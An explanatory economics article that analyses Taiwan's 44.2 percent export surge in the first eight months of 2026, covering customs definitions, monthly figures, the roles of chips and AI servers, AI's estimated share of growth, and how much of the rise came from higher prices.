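# Taiwan's 44 percent export surge in 2026 and the demand for AI hardware

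## What does the 44.2 percent figure measure, and how unusual is it?

Taiwan exported goods worth US$574.34 billion in the first eight months of 2026, 44.2 percent more than in the same months of 2025. Its companies include Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, and Hon Hai (Foxconn), Quanta and Wistron, which build computers that other companies sell under their own names. These firms supply much of the hardware that runs artificial intelligence (AI), and a worldwide surge in demand for it is the main reason exports have grown so fast.

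Taiwan's Ministry of Finance released the figure on 9 September 2026, along with a record result for August alone. According to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's August exports hit record high on AI-related demand* (2026), the ministry's statistics director, Beatrice Tsai, gave four reasons for the August record: demand for advanced AI chips, a world economy supported by AI investment, stocking up before the autumn's smartphone launches, and continued price rises caused by shortages in the electronics industry. Smartphone launches have little to do with the AI boom, and higher prices can raise the value of exports without any increase in the goods shipped. So even by the ministry's account, a 44 percent rise in exports does not mean that sales of AI hardware rose 44 percent. Tsai was still certain that AI was the main cause. August exports grew 41 percent, above the 31 to 35 percent the ministry had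 expected, and the Taipei Times quoted her as telling reporters, "We underestimated the strength of AI". Press reports were still repeating the eight-month total in October, after the nine-month total had been released.

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries a complete electronic circuit, with many billions of switches in advanced cases. An AI server is a computer built around many chips suited to AI work. Manufacturers sell AI servers singly or as a full rack, which is a cabinet of servers wired to work as one machine. Buyers use them to train AI models (to produce the models from data) or to run existing ones. Cloud companies own large data centres and rent out the computing power or use it for their own services. The largest of these companies are mostly American, and they buy AI servers in bulk.

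### What the ministry counts

The Customs Administration, an agency of the Ministry of Finance, compiles the export total from the value that exporters declare for each shipment of goods leaving Taiwan. The total excludes services and anything that Taiwanese companies make in factories abroad and ship from there.

The agency sets out its rules in *About Trade Statistics*. It values exports "free on board", meaning the price of the goods once loaded for departure. This value excludes duty, tax, and the freight and insurance for the journey to the buyer. Exports include re-exports, which are foreign goods that leave Taiwan unchanged or after too little processing to count as Taiwanese. Since 2016 the count has also included goods held in bonded warehouses, logistics centres and non-manufacturing businesses in the free trade zones before going abroad again.

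The 44.2 percent figure is based on gross exports, so the US$574 billion total does not measure Taiwan's earnings from the boom. When a server leaves Taiwan, its whole price counts as an export, including the part that pays for memory chips from South Korea. Taiwan's imports rose almost as fast as its exports over the eight months, by 40.4 percent to US$437.43 billion, and the ministry attributed part of August's surge in imports to the foreign components that AI manufacturers now buy.

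"Year on year" means that the ministry compares each month, or run of months, with the same period a year before. This is useful because Taiwan's exports have a strong seasonal pattern, with few working days early in the year and a busy stretch from late summer as electronics brands stock up, so the previous month is a poor basis for comparison. In February 2026, for example, exports were 24.3 percent below January's but 20.6 percent above those of February 2025. The growth rate also depends on the level of exports a year earlier, so a weak month in 2025 raises the rate for the same month in 2026, and a strong one lowers it.

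The ministry reports the total in current US dollars, without adjusting for inflation. If Taiwan sold the same number of chips at twice the price, the reported value of its chip exports would double. Tsai lists rising prices among the causes of the growth, so 44.2 percent cannot be the increase in the quantity of goods. Exchange rates also matter a little. Customs converts between Taiwan dollars and US dollars at a rate it fixes every ten days, and a stronger Taiwan dollar raises the US-dollar value of goods priced in local currency.

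Export orders, another monthly statistic in the same news reports, are often confused with exports. A different ministry, the Ministry of Economic Affairs, counts the orders that firms in Taiwan receive from abroad, wherever those firms plan to make the goods. If an American company orders servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer that will assemble them in Mexico, Taiwan records an export order but no export. Orders also come before shipments. In September 2026, orders came to US$114.21 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan’s September Export Orders Rise 62.4% to Record $114.21 Billion* (2026), while exports came to US$87.22 billion.

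Two of the ministry's 11 major export categories supplied 79.3 percent of exports in August. The first, officially "information, communication and audio-video products" and usually shortened to ICT products, includes servers, graphics cards, storage devices, laptops and network equipment such as switches and routers. The second, "parts of electronic products", or electronic components, consists almost entirely of chips. In January 2026, integrated circuits made up US$21.04 billion of its US$22.36 billion. A chip exported by itself counts as an electronic component, but the same chip mounted on a graphics card or inside a server counts as part of an ICT product. Customs has no separate category for AI goods, and chips for phones and data centres can be recorded on the same line of the statistics.

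### The eight months one by one

The table gives the ministry's first published figure for each month of 2026 and the growth rate published with it. The last column uses those two numbers to calculate the approximate figure for the same month a year earlier.

| 2026 | Exports (US$ billion) | Year on year (percent) | Same period of 2025, implied (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 65.77 | 69.9 | 38.7 |
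| February | 49.80 | 20.6 | 41.3 |
| March | 80.18 | 61.8 | 49.6 |
| April | 67.62 | 39.0 | 48.6 |
| May | 78.48 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| June | 74.83 | 40.3 | 53.3 |
| July | 75.30 | 32.9 | 56.7 |
| August | 82.40 | 41.0 | 58.4 |
| January to August, as published | 574.34 | 44.2 | 398.3 |
| September | 87.22 | 60.9 | 54.2 |
| October | 96.76 | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| January to October, as published | 758.29 | 47.7 | 513.4 |

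The eight monthly figures add up to US$574.38 billion, US$40 million more than the published total. Rounding and small corrections easily account for the difference.

The 2025 base is also consistent with the 44.2 percent figure. 張, a reporter for the Taiwanese financial site Anue, put exports for the first seven months of 2025 at US$339.94 billion when the ministry announced them that August. Adding about US$58.4 billion for August 2025 gives a little over US$398 billion, which matches the 2026 total divided by 1.442. Exports therefore rose by about US$176 billion. The base averages US$49.8 billion a month, the same amount Taiwan exported in February 2026, its weakest month of the year so far and one shortened by a long holiday.

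These statistics are preliminary. The Customs Administration corrects each year's monthly data the following February and revises the annual data the following September. The ministry first reported October 2025 exports of US$61.8 billion. The 58.9 percent growth it reported for October 2026 implies a base of only US$60.9 billion, so it appears to have lowered the earlier figure by roughly US$0.9 billion. Measured against the original figure, growth in October 2026 would have been 56.6 percent, about two points lower. A correction of that size would shift the eight-month rate by less than half a point.

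January and February are best considered together because Taiwanese businesses close for the Lunar New Year, which can fall anywhere from late January to the second half of February. The holiday fell in January in 2025 and in February in 2026, so January 2026 had more working days than a year earlier and February had fewer. Tsai attributed part of January's 69.9 percent growth to the low base left by the holiday, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's January exports rise for 27th straight month, hit new high* (2026). Growth slowed to 20.6 percent in February. Exports for the two months combined rose 44.5 percent to US$115.57 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's February exports rise for 28th straight month, hit new high* (2026), which is almost exactly the rate for the eight months as a whole.

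The holiday had the opposite effect a year earlier. Exports rose 31.5 percent in February 2025, to US$41.31 billion, and the Taipei Times (2025) listed a low base linked to the Lunar New Year among the reasons, along with AI demand and buyers bringing purchases forward. The holiday doesn't distort the eight-month figure, because it falls within the eight months in both years.

From March on, exports set records so often that rankings went out of date within weeks. Judging by the figures in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan reports record monthly exports in March* (2026), March was the first month above US$80 billion. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's April exports soar almost 40% on AI boom* ranked April's US$67.62 billion as the second-highest monthly total ever. Four weeks later, Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's exports hit 2nd highest level in May on AI boom* (2026) put May in second place. By the end of October,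 April had fallen to eighth.

July had the slowest growth of any month after February, at 32.9 percent, in large part because July 2025 had been a record month. Exports in July 2026 were still the third-highest on record at the time. The year-earlier base, shown in the last column of the table, rises from US$38.7 billion in January to US$60.9 billion in October, so the same percentage growth represents more dollars later in the year. January's 69.9 percent growth amounted to about US$27 billion of extra exports, while October's 58.9 percent amounted to about US$36 billion.

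The 44.2 percent figure reported around the world is the lowest of all the year-to-date growth rates for 2026. The rate was 51.1 percent after the first quarter and 47.1 percent after the first half. It fell to 44.7 percent in July and 44.2 percent in August, then rose to 46.2 percent in September and 47.7 percent in October.

### Against Taiwan's own past

Three years earlier, Taiwan's exports were shrinking, and they fell year on year for 12 months in a row up to August 2023. The Taipei Times reported that exports in the first nine months of 2023 were down 13.8 percent, to US$316.98 billion, a worse result than in South Korea, Japan, Singapore or China. Businesses had overstocked and spent a year running down their inventories, and the comparison was with unusually high exports during the pandemic. Tsai said at the time that the episode highlighted how exposed Taiwan was to downturns in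 the technology cycle. That remark is more relevant now because technology makes up a much larger share of exports.

Exports began to recover in September 2023, when they rose 3.4 percent. They fell 4.5 percent in October, to US$38.11 billion, because weak demand for most other products outweighed strong sales of AI equipment, according to the Taipei Times. Growth resumed in November 2023, and exports were higher than a year earlier in every month from then through October 2026.

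The annual totals indicate that the 44.2 percent growth is not inflated by recovery from the 2023 slump. Exports rose 34.9 percent in 2025 to US$640.75 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's exports, imports, trade surplus smash records in 2025* (2026), which implies a 2024 total of about US$475 billion. That was within one percent of the previous full-year record of US$479.4 billion, set in 2022, so the recovery was over by the end of 2024, and the growth since then has taken exports beyond the old record.

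Taiwan's monthly exports first passed US$60 billion in October 2025, the Taipei Times reported. Since then, only February 2026, when the Lunar New Year holiday fell, is known to have been well below that level, and exports first passed US$90 billion in October 2026. Comparing Augusts avoids the effect of the holiday. August 2024 exports of US$43.64 billion were a record high at the time, according to Taiwan News, and August 2026 exports were 89 percent higher.

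Most notably, export growth has sped up from an already high level. Exports grew by roughly US$166 billion in all of 2025 and by US$176 billion in just the first eight months of 2026. Growth above 40 percent is easier to reach after a crash. Tsai called the 44.5 percent growth in January and February the highest for those months in 16 years, a comparison that goes back to early 2010, when world trade was rebounding from the financial crisis. By contrast, the 2026 growth followed a record year for Taiwan's exports.

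The length of the run has drawn as much attention as its size. August 2026 was the 34th consecutive month of growth, matching the longest run on record, from November 1985 to August 1988. Focus Taiwan's *September exports hit record monthly high, extend growth to 35 months* (2026) reports that September broke the record. October extended the run to 36 months. The run is weaker evidence than the totals because it counts months of growth regardless of how much exports grew. A rise of 1 percent extends it as much as a rise of 61 percent, and a shift in a holiday can end it. In March 2025, after 16 months of growth, Tsai warned that exports might contract that month because of a high base and unease over US trade policy. Exports instead kept growing, and the growth rate for March 2026 implies that they reached about US$49.6 billion in March 2025, far above the US$43.64 billion that had been a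 record in August 2024.

### Against other countries

According to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's June exports hit third-highest monthly level on record* (2026), Taiwan's exports rose 47.1 percent in the first half of 2026. Of the other exporters in the ministry's comparison, only South Korea grew faster, at 48.4 percent. Tsai added that Taiwan's run of growth, then 32 months, was the longest of any major economy.

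South Korea's exports have since grown even faster, nearly doubling in November 2026 to US$121.6 billion. Chips made up US$62.98 billion of that after rising 259 percent in a year, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026). Growth this fast is rare among trading economies, but Taiwan and South Korea, which both depend heavily on chips, have had it at the same time. For one of them, it came just after a record year and three years after a slump that hit it harder than its rivals. This suggests that Taiwan's surge is mostly due to what it sells, and much less to anything it changed in 2026.

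### Since August

Exports have been stronger since the period the headline figure covers. In September they rose 60.9 percent to US$87.22 billion, bringing the nine-month total to US$661.55 billion, according to the ministry's 8 October release, as reported in 黃 (2026), *台灣出口又噴了！9月衝上872億美元、年增逾6成 進出口、出超「三創高」*. That was already more than in all of 2025. October exports of US$96.76 billion raised the ten-month total to US$758.29 billion, up 47.7 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan’s October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026). In August, Tsai had said that full-year exports might pass US$850 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's exports could top US$850 billion in 2026* (2026). To reach that level, November and December exports combined need to total less than October's alone. The ministry publishes the November figure on 9 December and expects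 growth of 47 to 51 percent.

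## Which goods account for the growth, and how far is AI the cause?

Exports in August 2026 were US$23.97 billion higher than in August 2025, and the two technology categories accounted for 90 percent of the increase. The table uses the ministry's figures as reported in 卡優新聞網's *AI浪潮捲起千堆雪 8月出口824億美元新高* (2026). The increases for metals and machinery are calculated from their August values and growth rates.

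| Goods | Increase on August 2025 (US$ billion) | Share of total increase (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic components | 11.83 | 49.4 |
| of which integrated circuits | 11.55 | 48.2 |
| ICT products | 9.76 | 40.7 |
| of which computers and attached units | 6.87 | 28.7 |
| Mineral products, mostly refined oil | 0.83 | 3.5 |
| Base metals | 0.54 | 2.3 |
| Machinery | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| Everything else, net | 0.66 | 2.8 |
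| Total | 23.97 | 100 |

Chips sold by themselves made up nearly half the increase. Component exports grew 58 percent and, as 陳 (2026) reported in *8月出口824億美元創新高 連34紅追平史上最長紀錄*, exceeded US$30 billion for the first time. Exports of ICT products grew 41.8 percent. Most of that growth came from "computers and attached units", the ministry's name for data-processing machines, which include servers. Exports of these machines grew 40.4 percent, which implies a rise from about US$17.0 billion to US$23.9 billion. They made up 72 percent of all ICT exports that month.

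Exports outside the two categories grew 16.3 percent, according to ETtoday's *8月出口824億美元創新高 財部：「連34紅」追平史上最長上升週期* (2026). Two of the ministry's 11 categories shrank: textiles, and plastics and rubber.

### January to September

August was one month, and a fairly good one for traditional industries. Over a longer period the growth is even more concentrated. The ministry's nine-month figures, as 黃 reported them, put total exports at US$661.55 billion, up 46.2 percent. The two technology categories made up 79 percent of that and grew 59.5 percent. Those four numbers are enough to work out how much of the increase came from technology:

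- The total a year earlier was 661.55 ÷ 1.462, or US$452.5 billion, so exports rose by about US$209 billion.
- The two categories came to 79 percent of 661.55, or US$522.6 billion. A year earlier they came to 522.6 ÷ 1.595, or US$327.7 billion. They rose by about US$195 billion.
- 195 ÷ 209 is 93 percent.
- Everything else rose by the remaining US$14 billion, from US$124.8 billion to US$138.9 billion, which is 11 percent.

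Rounding changes the contribution by less than one point, whether the true share was 78.5 or 79.5 percent. Subtracting September leaves the eight months covered by the headline figure, and the result is similar. The two categories supplied about 94 percent of the increase over those months, and other exports grew roughly 10 percent.

Taiwan's other exports also grew in 2026, at a rate that would have been good in most years. They added little to the 44 percent increase because they started as barely a quarter of total exports and grew about a fifth as fast.

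### Did servers or chips lead?

News reports often describe servers as leading the boom. Chips contributed much more than servers in August, but the monthly growth rates show that August was unusual.

| 2026 | ICT products, year on year (percent) | Electronic components, year on year (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| January | 129.8 | 59.8 |
| March | 134.5 | 44.0 |
| April | 62.3 | 33.7 |
| May | 75.2 | 56.0 |
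| July | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| August | 41.8 | 58.0 |
| September | 103.0 | 45.3 |
| October | 72.9 | 61.4 |

The rates up to May come from four Trading Economics reports by Coloma: for January, *Taiwan Trade Surplus Exceeds Forecasts* (2026); for March, *Taiwan Trade Surplus Hits 5-Month High* (2026); for April, *Taiwan Trade Surplus Misses Expectations* (2026); and for May, a June report with the same title as the one for January. The July rates come from Focus Taiwan's *AI boosts Taiwan's July exports; electronics component sales hit high*, and the October rates from 何 (2026), *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高*.

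ICT products grew faster in six of these eight months. They fell behind in July and August largely because their exports had already grown so much a year earlier, by 87.1 percent in July 2025, as 張 reported, and by 79.9 percent in August 2025, according to CME Group (2025). The September 2026 growth of 103 percent was measured against a lower base. It implies that ICT exports in September 2025 were only about US$19.3 billion, some US$4 billion less than in August 2025. Server shipments vary widely from month to month, so a single month is weak evidence of which category is growing faster.

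The dollar amounts for the eight months indicate that ICT products added more to export growth than components did. ETtoday gives the ministry's figure for ICT products over the period as US$251.84 billion, already more than in any previous full year. Subtracting this from the combined total leaves about US$200 billion for components. The two categories together rose by about US$165 billion, and components would have had to grow by around 70 percent to supply half of that. Their six monthly growth rates up to August in the table are all lower. The simple average of those rates is about 50 percent, at which components would have added roughly US$67 billion and ICT products US$98 billion.

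Exports of data-processing machines alone can only be roughly estimated. If the machines made up 72 percent of ICT exports throughout the eight months, as they did in August, they were worth about US$180 billion. They also supplied 70 percent of August's increase in ICT exports, while chips supplied 98 percent of the increase in components. Applying those proportions to the whole period gives an increase of about US$69 billion for the machines and US$65 billion for chips. The ICT category led the growth from January to August, but the gap between these two estimates is much smaller than their likely error, so they are too rough to show whether the machines alone contributed more than chips.

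### What the customs codes can and cannot identify

Customs officers classify goods by type using the Harmonized System, a list of product codes that most trading countries share. AI hardware falls under several of these codes.

| Code | What it covers | AI goods in it | Other goods in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471 | Data-processing machines and their units | AI servers, full racks, some graphics cards | Laptops, desktops, ordinary servers, disk drives |
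| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories for those machines | Server boards and chassis, some graphics cards | PC motherboards, gaming cards |
| 8517.62 | Equipment for sending and receiving data | Data-centre switches | Home and office routers |
| 8523.51 | Solid-state storage | Drives for AI servers | Drives for PCs, memory cards |
| 8542 | Integrated circuits | AI processors and their memory | Chips for phones, cars and appliances |

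The first four belong to the ministry's ICT category, and the last to electronic components. Longer codes separate some of the goods. Laptops, for example, have their own subdivision of 8471, and processors and memory chips have separate subdivisions of 8542. But none of these subdivisions depends on what the buyer will do with the product, so a server that runs a bank's accounts can share a code with one that trains a language model. Graphics cards are especially hard to classify, because they can count as units of a computer or as parts for one, depending on how complete they are.

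Broader official categories are even less useful for identifying AI demand. In August, Taiwan's imports of consumer goods rose by US$1.6 billion, and 卡優新聞網 reports that solid-state storage devices accounted for US$1.21 billion of the increase. Data centres use the same kind of device.

The case that AI caused the growth therefore has to rest on other evidence.

### The case for AI

ICT exports surged before component exports did, which is good evidence of AI's role. In August 2024, ICT exports rose 71.3 percent while component exports rose 0.1 percent, and in July 2024 component exports had fallen 12.0 percent, according to CME Group (2024). In an ordinary electronics recovery, exports of chips for phones and PCs would have picked up at about the same time as exports of the finished goods. The gap fits AI servers well, because the chips mounted in them count as ICT products. Chip exports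 sped up later, rising 34.6 percent in August 2025 and 58 percent in August 2026.

ICT exports reached a record US$12.99 billion in August 2024, a figure slightly inflated by a typhoon in late July that had pushed some shipments into August (Taipei Times, 2024). Even so, they were two and a half times as large two years later. Over the same period, component exports slightly more than doubled, while all other exports together grew by about 10 percent. The contrast was starker in the first seven months of 2025, when the two technology categories grew 43.1 percent and other goods 1.9 percent, according to 張. Because the boom bypassed most of Taiwan's industries, a general rise in world demand cannot be the main cause.

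Tsai said in September that demand for servers, storage, switches and routers was still strengthening, while rising component prices held back demand for laptops, with some purchases made early and others postponed. Exports of data-processing machines still rose 40.4 percent, and with laptops weak, most of that increase must have come from servers and other data-centre equipment. On 8 October, the ministry named servers, graphics cards, storage and network equipment as the main products behind the doubling of ICT exports in September.

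Taiwan's imports are also consistent with growth driven by AI. By August 2026, Taiwan had bought US$40.3 billion more in memory chips from South Korea that year than it had sold there, according to ETtoday. Tsai noted that this deficit and Taiwan's surplus with the United States had both grown sharply over about three years, and she linked them to the AI boom and the division of work between the three countries. Manufacturers would have had no reason to import so much memory if they were only selling more of Taiwan's own products.

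The ministry's explanation is informed opinion about the main cause, and it deserves some weight because officials see far more detail than they publish. But it does not measure how much AI contributed. Tsai listed four causes for August without estimating the size of any of them, and her remark that the ministry had underestimated AI came after exports had beaten the forecast for that month.

### What company sales add

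Company accounts provide an independent check on the customs data. TSMC (2026) reported revenue of NT$514.81 billion for August, up 53.3 percent from a year earlier, which is close to the 58 percent growth in component exports. Its revenue for the first eight months rose 39.3 percent, to NT$3,386.87 billion.

That is strong growth, though slower than the roughly 50 percent estimated above for component exports. TSMC's revenue rose by about NT$955 billion, or roughly US$30 billion at the exchange rates of recent years, which is about half the estimated increase in component exports. The comparison is loose, because TSMC also has factories abroad and its sales to customers in Taiwan do not count as exports. It still suggests that a good part of the increase came from other chipmakers, memory, and foreign chips passing through Taiwan. ETtoday quotes Tsai as saying that memory exports rose in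 both price and volume in August. AI servers use large amounts of memory, but every phone and laptop uses it too.

TSMC's monthly release confirms that Taiwan's largest chipmaker was selling much more, but it gives only total sales and doesn't separate AI processors from phone chips.

Sales by server makers such as Hon Hai, Quanta and Wistron are a poor guide to Taiwan's exports because these companies make most of their products abroad. In an August 2026 analysis of where firms fill their export orders, the Ministry of Economic Affairs found that factories in Taiwan produced only 25.9 percent of the information and communication products ordered in 2025. Southeast Asia produced 15 percent and the Americas 12.6 percent. For electronic products, mainly chips, the share made in Taiwan was 66.4 percent, so chipmakers' sales track exports much better.

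### The other causes

The most serious rival explanation, also in that analysis, is that manufacturers have moved production back to Taiwan. When a company moves a server line from China to Taiwan, Taiwan's exports rise even if the world buys no more servers than before. ICT products became Taiwan's largest export category in 2025, with 39.2 percent of the total, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs credited this to returning production lines as well as to AI. The trade dispute between the United States and China had led companies to rearrange their supply chains, and since 2019 the Taiwanese government has run a programme to bring manufacturers home. By August 2026, investment under the programme had reached NT$1.4978 trillion.

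Relocation probably explains some of the growth, but it began too early to be the main cause. The programme was already four years old in 2023, when Taiwan's exports were shrinking. It also can't explain South Korea, where exports have surged just as fast because of chips. The two causes are hard to separate, since the ministry describes the returning production lines as high-end, and AI servers are among the products that make such lines worth running in Taiwan. It seems that AI created the demand and relocation increased the share of it that Taiwan supplied.

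New phones are a weaker explanation for the growth than their place on Tsai's list suggests. Taiwan supplies many of their chips, and Taipei Times reported that the ministry expected Apple's new iPhones, including a folding model, to support electronics suppliers. But phone brands stock up every summer, so the August 2025 figures included similar orders, and phones add to year-on-year growth only to the extent that the 2026 launches were bigger. A folding iPhone may have made them somewhat bigger, but it could hardly explain why ICT exports more than doubled in January and March, months before the autumn stocking began.

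Other stock-building is harder to rule out. Customers who fear shortages or higher prices order early, and customs data don't distinguish an AI server bought early from one needed at once. Early buying may reduce later orders, even if customers want the equipment for AI.

Ordinary computers and storage matter more for interpreting the codes than for explaining the growth. Laptop demand was weak, so laptops did little to raise the total. The role of storage is less clear, because higher memory prices raise the value of drives for both PCs and data centres.

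Exports of refined oil products, which have nothing to do with AI, rose 74.3 percent in August as oil prices climbed. That added US$0.78 billion, about 3 percent of the total increase in exports. Metals, also helped by world prices, added another 2 percent. Some of the remaining growth is partly due to AI, since Tsai attributed growth in electrical equipment mainly to AI-related business and growth in machinery partly to new chip factories.

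### How large is the AI share?

The two technology categories account for about 94 percent of the eight-month increase, which sets an upper limit on AI's share. The actual share is lower, because those categories also contain phone chips, PC memory and ordinary servers, and sales of some of these surely grew.

A more realistic estimate compares growth in the technology categories with growth in all other exports, which was 11.3 percent over the first nine months. At that rate, technology exports would have risen by US$37 billion. They rose by US$195 billion, and the excess of US$158 billion was about 76 percent of the increase in total exports. AI also helped some other exports, which makes the benchmark too high and the AI share too low. But technology exports might have outpaced the rest even without AI, as they have in many earlier years, which would make the share too high.

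If half of the eight-month increase in components and a quarter of the increase in ICT products had nothing to do with AI, AI's share on the estimates above would fall to 61 percent, or about US$107 billion out of US$176 billion. These assumptions are deliberately harsh, and nothing in the evidence requires them, particularly for ICT products, where laptops were weak and servers strong.

A reasonable range for AI's share of the growth is therefore 60 to 90 percent, with three-quarters as a central estimate. On that estimate, AI accounted for about 33 of the 44.2 percentage points, and exports would have grown about 11 percent without it. Exports are measured in dollars, so the 33 points include any effect of AI demand on chip and memory prices as well as the extra hardware shipped.

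## How much of the rise comes from higher prices?

Export value is price times quantity, so the 44.2 percent growth in dollars includes both. Dividing it by the growth in price leaves the growth in quantity, which economists call "volume":

volume growth = 1.442 ÷ (1 + price rise) − 1

Volume grew about 31 percent if prices rose 10 percent, and about 20 percent if they rose 20 percent. Subtracting the price rise from 44.2 percent would overstate volume growth, because the additional goods also sold at the higher prices.

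### The official price index

Taiwan's statistics office, the Directorate General of Budget, Accounting and Statistics, publishes a monthly export price index in both US and Taiwan dollars. In US dollars, export prices were 23.05 percent higher in August 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Taiwan's inflation tops 2% threshold for 4th straight month* (Focus Taiwan, 2026). *通膨壓力未退！10月CPI連6月破2% 台幣貶值推升進口物價漲逾3成* (黃, 2026) puts the October rise at 26.38 percent. The table combines these price increases with export values for the same months.

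| | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in export value, US dollars (percent) | 41.0 | 58.9 |
| Rise in export prices, US dollars (percent) | 23.05 | 26.38 |
| Growth in volume, calculated (percent) | 14.6 | 25.7 |
| Extra exports due to volume (US$ billion) | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Extra exports due to prices (US$ billion) | 15.4 | 20.2 |

Higher prices accounted for nearly two-thirds of the 41 percent rise in Taiwan's export value in August. The volume of goods shipped was about 15 percent higher than a year earlier. Volume picked up in October, but higher prices still accounted for more than half of the increase in value.

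Prices mattered less over the eight months as a whole, because most of the price rise came late. Producer prices, which measure what Taiwan's producers charge, are a useful guide to the timing. They were 3.94 percent higher than a year earlier in March and 8.54 percent higher in April (Trading Economics, *Taiwan Export Prices*, 2026). The year-on-year increase reached 16.94 percent in July (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan's inflation stays above 2% for third straight month in July*, 2026), 18.12 percent in September (黃, *通膨又升溫！9月CPI年增2.73% 油價、外食、電費都變貴*, 2026) and 19.66 percent in October. It averaged 11.12 percent over the first ten months (Xinhua, *Inflation in Taiwan exceeds warning threshold for 6th straight month*, 2026), and about 9 percent over the first eight.

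Goods that Hong Kong imported from Taiwan cost 16.5 percent more in May than a year earlier, and 9.1 percent more over January to May (Hong Kong government, 2026). Hong Kong pegs its currency to the US dollar, so these are close to the price rises in US dollars. But Hong Kong buys its own mix of Taiwanese goods, so the figures are only a rough guide to Taiwan's export prices overall.

Higher prices may account for about two-fifths of the rise in Taiwan's exports from January to August. This estimate assumes that export prices were 9.1 percent higher than a year earlier from January to May, as Hong Kong's figures suggest, and 23 percent higher from June to August. At year-earlier prices, the US$341.83 billion exported in the first five months would have been worth about US$313 billion, and the US$232.5 billion exported in the next three about US$189 billion. The total of US$502 billion is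 26 percent more than Taiwan exported in the same months of 2025. On this estimate, prices over the eight months were about 14 percent higher than a year earlier, which added about US$72 billion of the US$176 billion increase in exports.

The estimate could easily be off by several points. If prices had risen as fast in every month as they did in August, volume would have grown only 17 percent, but the producer prices and Hong Kong's figures both make that very unlikely. A 10 percent price rise, with volume up 31 percent, is more plausible.

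The national accounts also show that Taiwan was not merely charging more for the same goods. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, grew 14.36 percent in the third quarter after adjusting for price changes, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan GDP Grows 14.36% as AI Demand Lifts Third-Quarter Output* (2026). GDP does not measure export volume, but AI-linked exports and investment were the main cause of that growth.

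### Memory and other scarce parts

The statistics office attributed August's rise in export prices mainly to more expensive electronic components (卡優新聞網, *8月物價指數漲2.04％ 外食費連3月升破3％*, 2026). Memory chips, which hold the data a processor is working on, are the clearest example. A new memory factory takes years to build, so a jump in demand from makers of AI servers raises prices long before it raises output.

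Taiwan buys much of its memory abroad, so the shortage has raised import prices too. Machinery, electrical and video equipment cost 31.7 percent more to import in October than a year earlier, in US dollars. The statistics office attributed this to AI demand for memory and other components, according to 卡優新聞網's *10月物價年增率2.33％ 外食費連5月漲逾3％* (2026). *10월 수출물가 상승 전환⋯환율·유가 하락에 수입물가 ↓* (홍, 2026) reports a 45.5 percent rise that month in the overall export prices of South Korea, the main supplier, measured in contract currencies. Consumers in Taiwan also paid 9.75 percent more for computers, computer equipment and software in September than a year earlier, and 黃 named memory as a cause.

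American statistics suggest that hardware prices were already rising early in the year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, or BLS (2026), found that import prices for capital goods rose 1.3 percent in February, the largest increase since the monthly series began in December 1988. Computers, peripherals and semiconductors were among the main causes, along with industrial and service machinery.

Taiwan's Ministry of Finance has repeatedly mentioned prices in its monthly export reports. In March, Tsai said that rising component costs had led manufacturers to buy early, and Taipei Times reported that the export price index was rising at its fastest pace in nearly four years. Higher prices therefore raised the quantity shipped that month as well as the value of each shipment. In April, she said that tight supplies had made it easier for local suppliers to charge more without losing customers.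 Focus Taiwan reported that April's exports still fell short of the ministry's forecast of at least US$70 billion because shipments of some ICT products had passed their peak.

In May the ministry said that higher prices for technology products had raised export values. It cited supply bottlenecks as one reason for August's record, and price increases, AI demand and the usual busy season as reasons for September's. The ministry gave no estimate of the price effect in these remarks, so the estimate has to come from the price index.

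AI demand caused most of this price rise, but because of it, the quantity of hardware exported grew less than its dollar value.

Import prices rose about as much as export prices, so a given quantity of Taiwan's exports bought about the same quantity of imports as it had a year earlier. In US dollars, import prices rose 20.45 percent in August, a little less than export prices. In October they rose 26.72 percent, the most since March 1980 and slightly more than export prices.

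### Oil

Exports of refined petroleum products jumped 74 percent in August, after months of growth in mineral exports, which are mostly refined fuel. Mineral exports rose 12.7 percent in April, 72.4 percent in May and 52.1 percent in July, and each time the ministry pointed to the price of crude oil. Higher oil prices also helped exports of plastics and rubber, which rose 5.9 percent in May, according to Focus Taiwan.

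Oil prices rose further after the eight months ended. Dubai crude, a benchmark for oil sold in Asia, rose from an average of US$88.75 a barrel in August to US$113.71 in September, according to *국제유가 급등에 수입물가 4개월 만에 반등⋯수출물가 두 달째 하락* (홍, 2026). It fell to US$110.73 in October.

Higher mineral prices raised Taiwan's import bill far more than the value of its exports. Import prices for minerals were 58.35 percent higher in October than a year earlier, but mineral products made up only about 2 percent of exports in August 2025. Even if higher prices caused all of the 70.2 percent growth in mineral exports in August 2026, they would account for only about 1.4 percentage points of the 23 percent rise in export prices.

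The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the rise in technology prices. The two technology categories made up about three-quarters of exports in August 2025. If the prices of all goods other than technology and minerals had stayed flat, technology prices would have had to rise about 29 percent to produce the overall increase in export prices. Some of those other prices, including metal prices, rose, so the true figure is probably a bit lower.

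### Why servers are hard to price

A price index is supposed to compare the same product at two dates. That works well for diesel and reasonably well for memory chips, since a chip of a given type and size does the same job as it did last year. It works badly for AI servers because manufacturers keep replacing them with models that do more and cost more.

Take an invented example. A rack of servers sells for US$3 million, and a year later its successor sells for US$4 million and does twice the work. Statisticians can handle the change in several ways:

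- They can treat the two racks as the same product. The price has risen 33 percent and the volume is unchanged.
- They can treat the new rack as a different product and record no price change when it enters the index. The extra US$1 million then counts as volume.
- They can price the work that the rack does. The price has fallen by a third and the volume has doubled.

The customs value is US$4 million in every case. A more expensive rack may therefore be a better product or may just contain more expensive memory, and in 2026 both were probably true.

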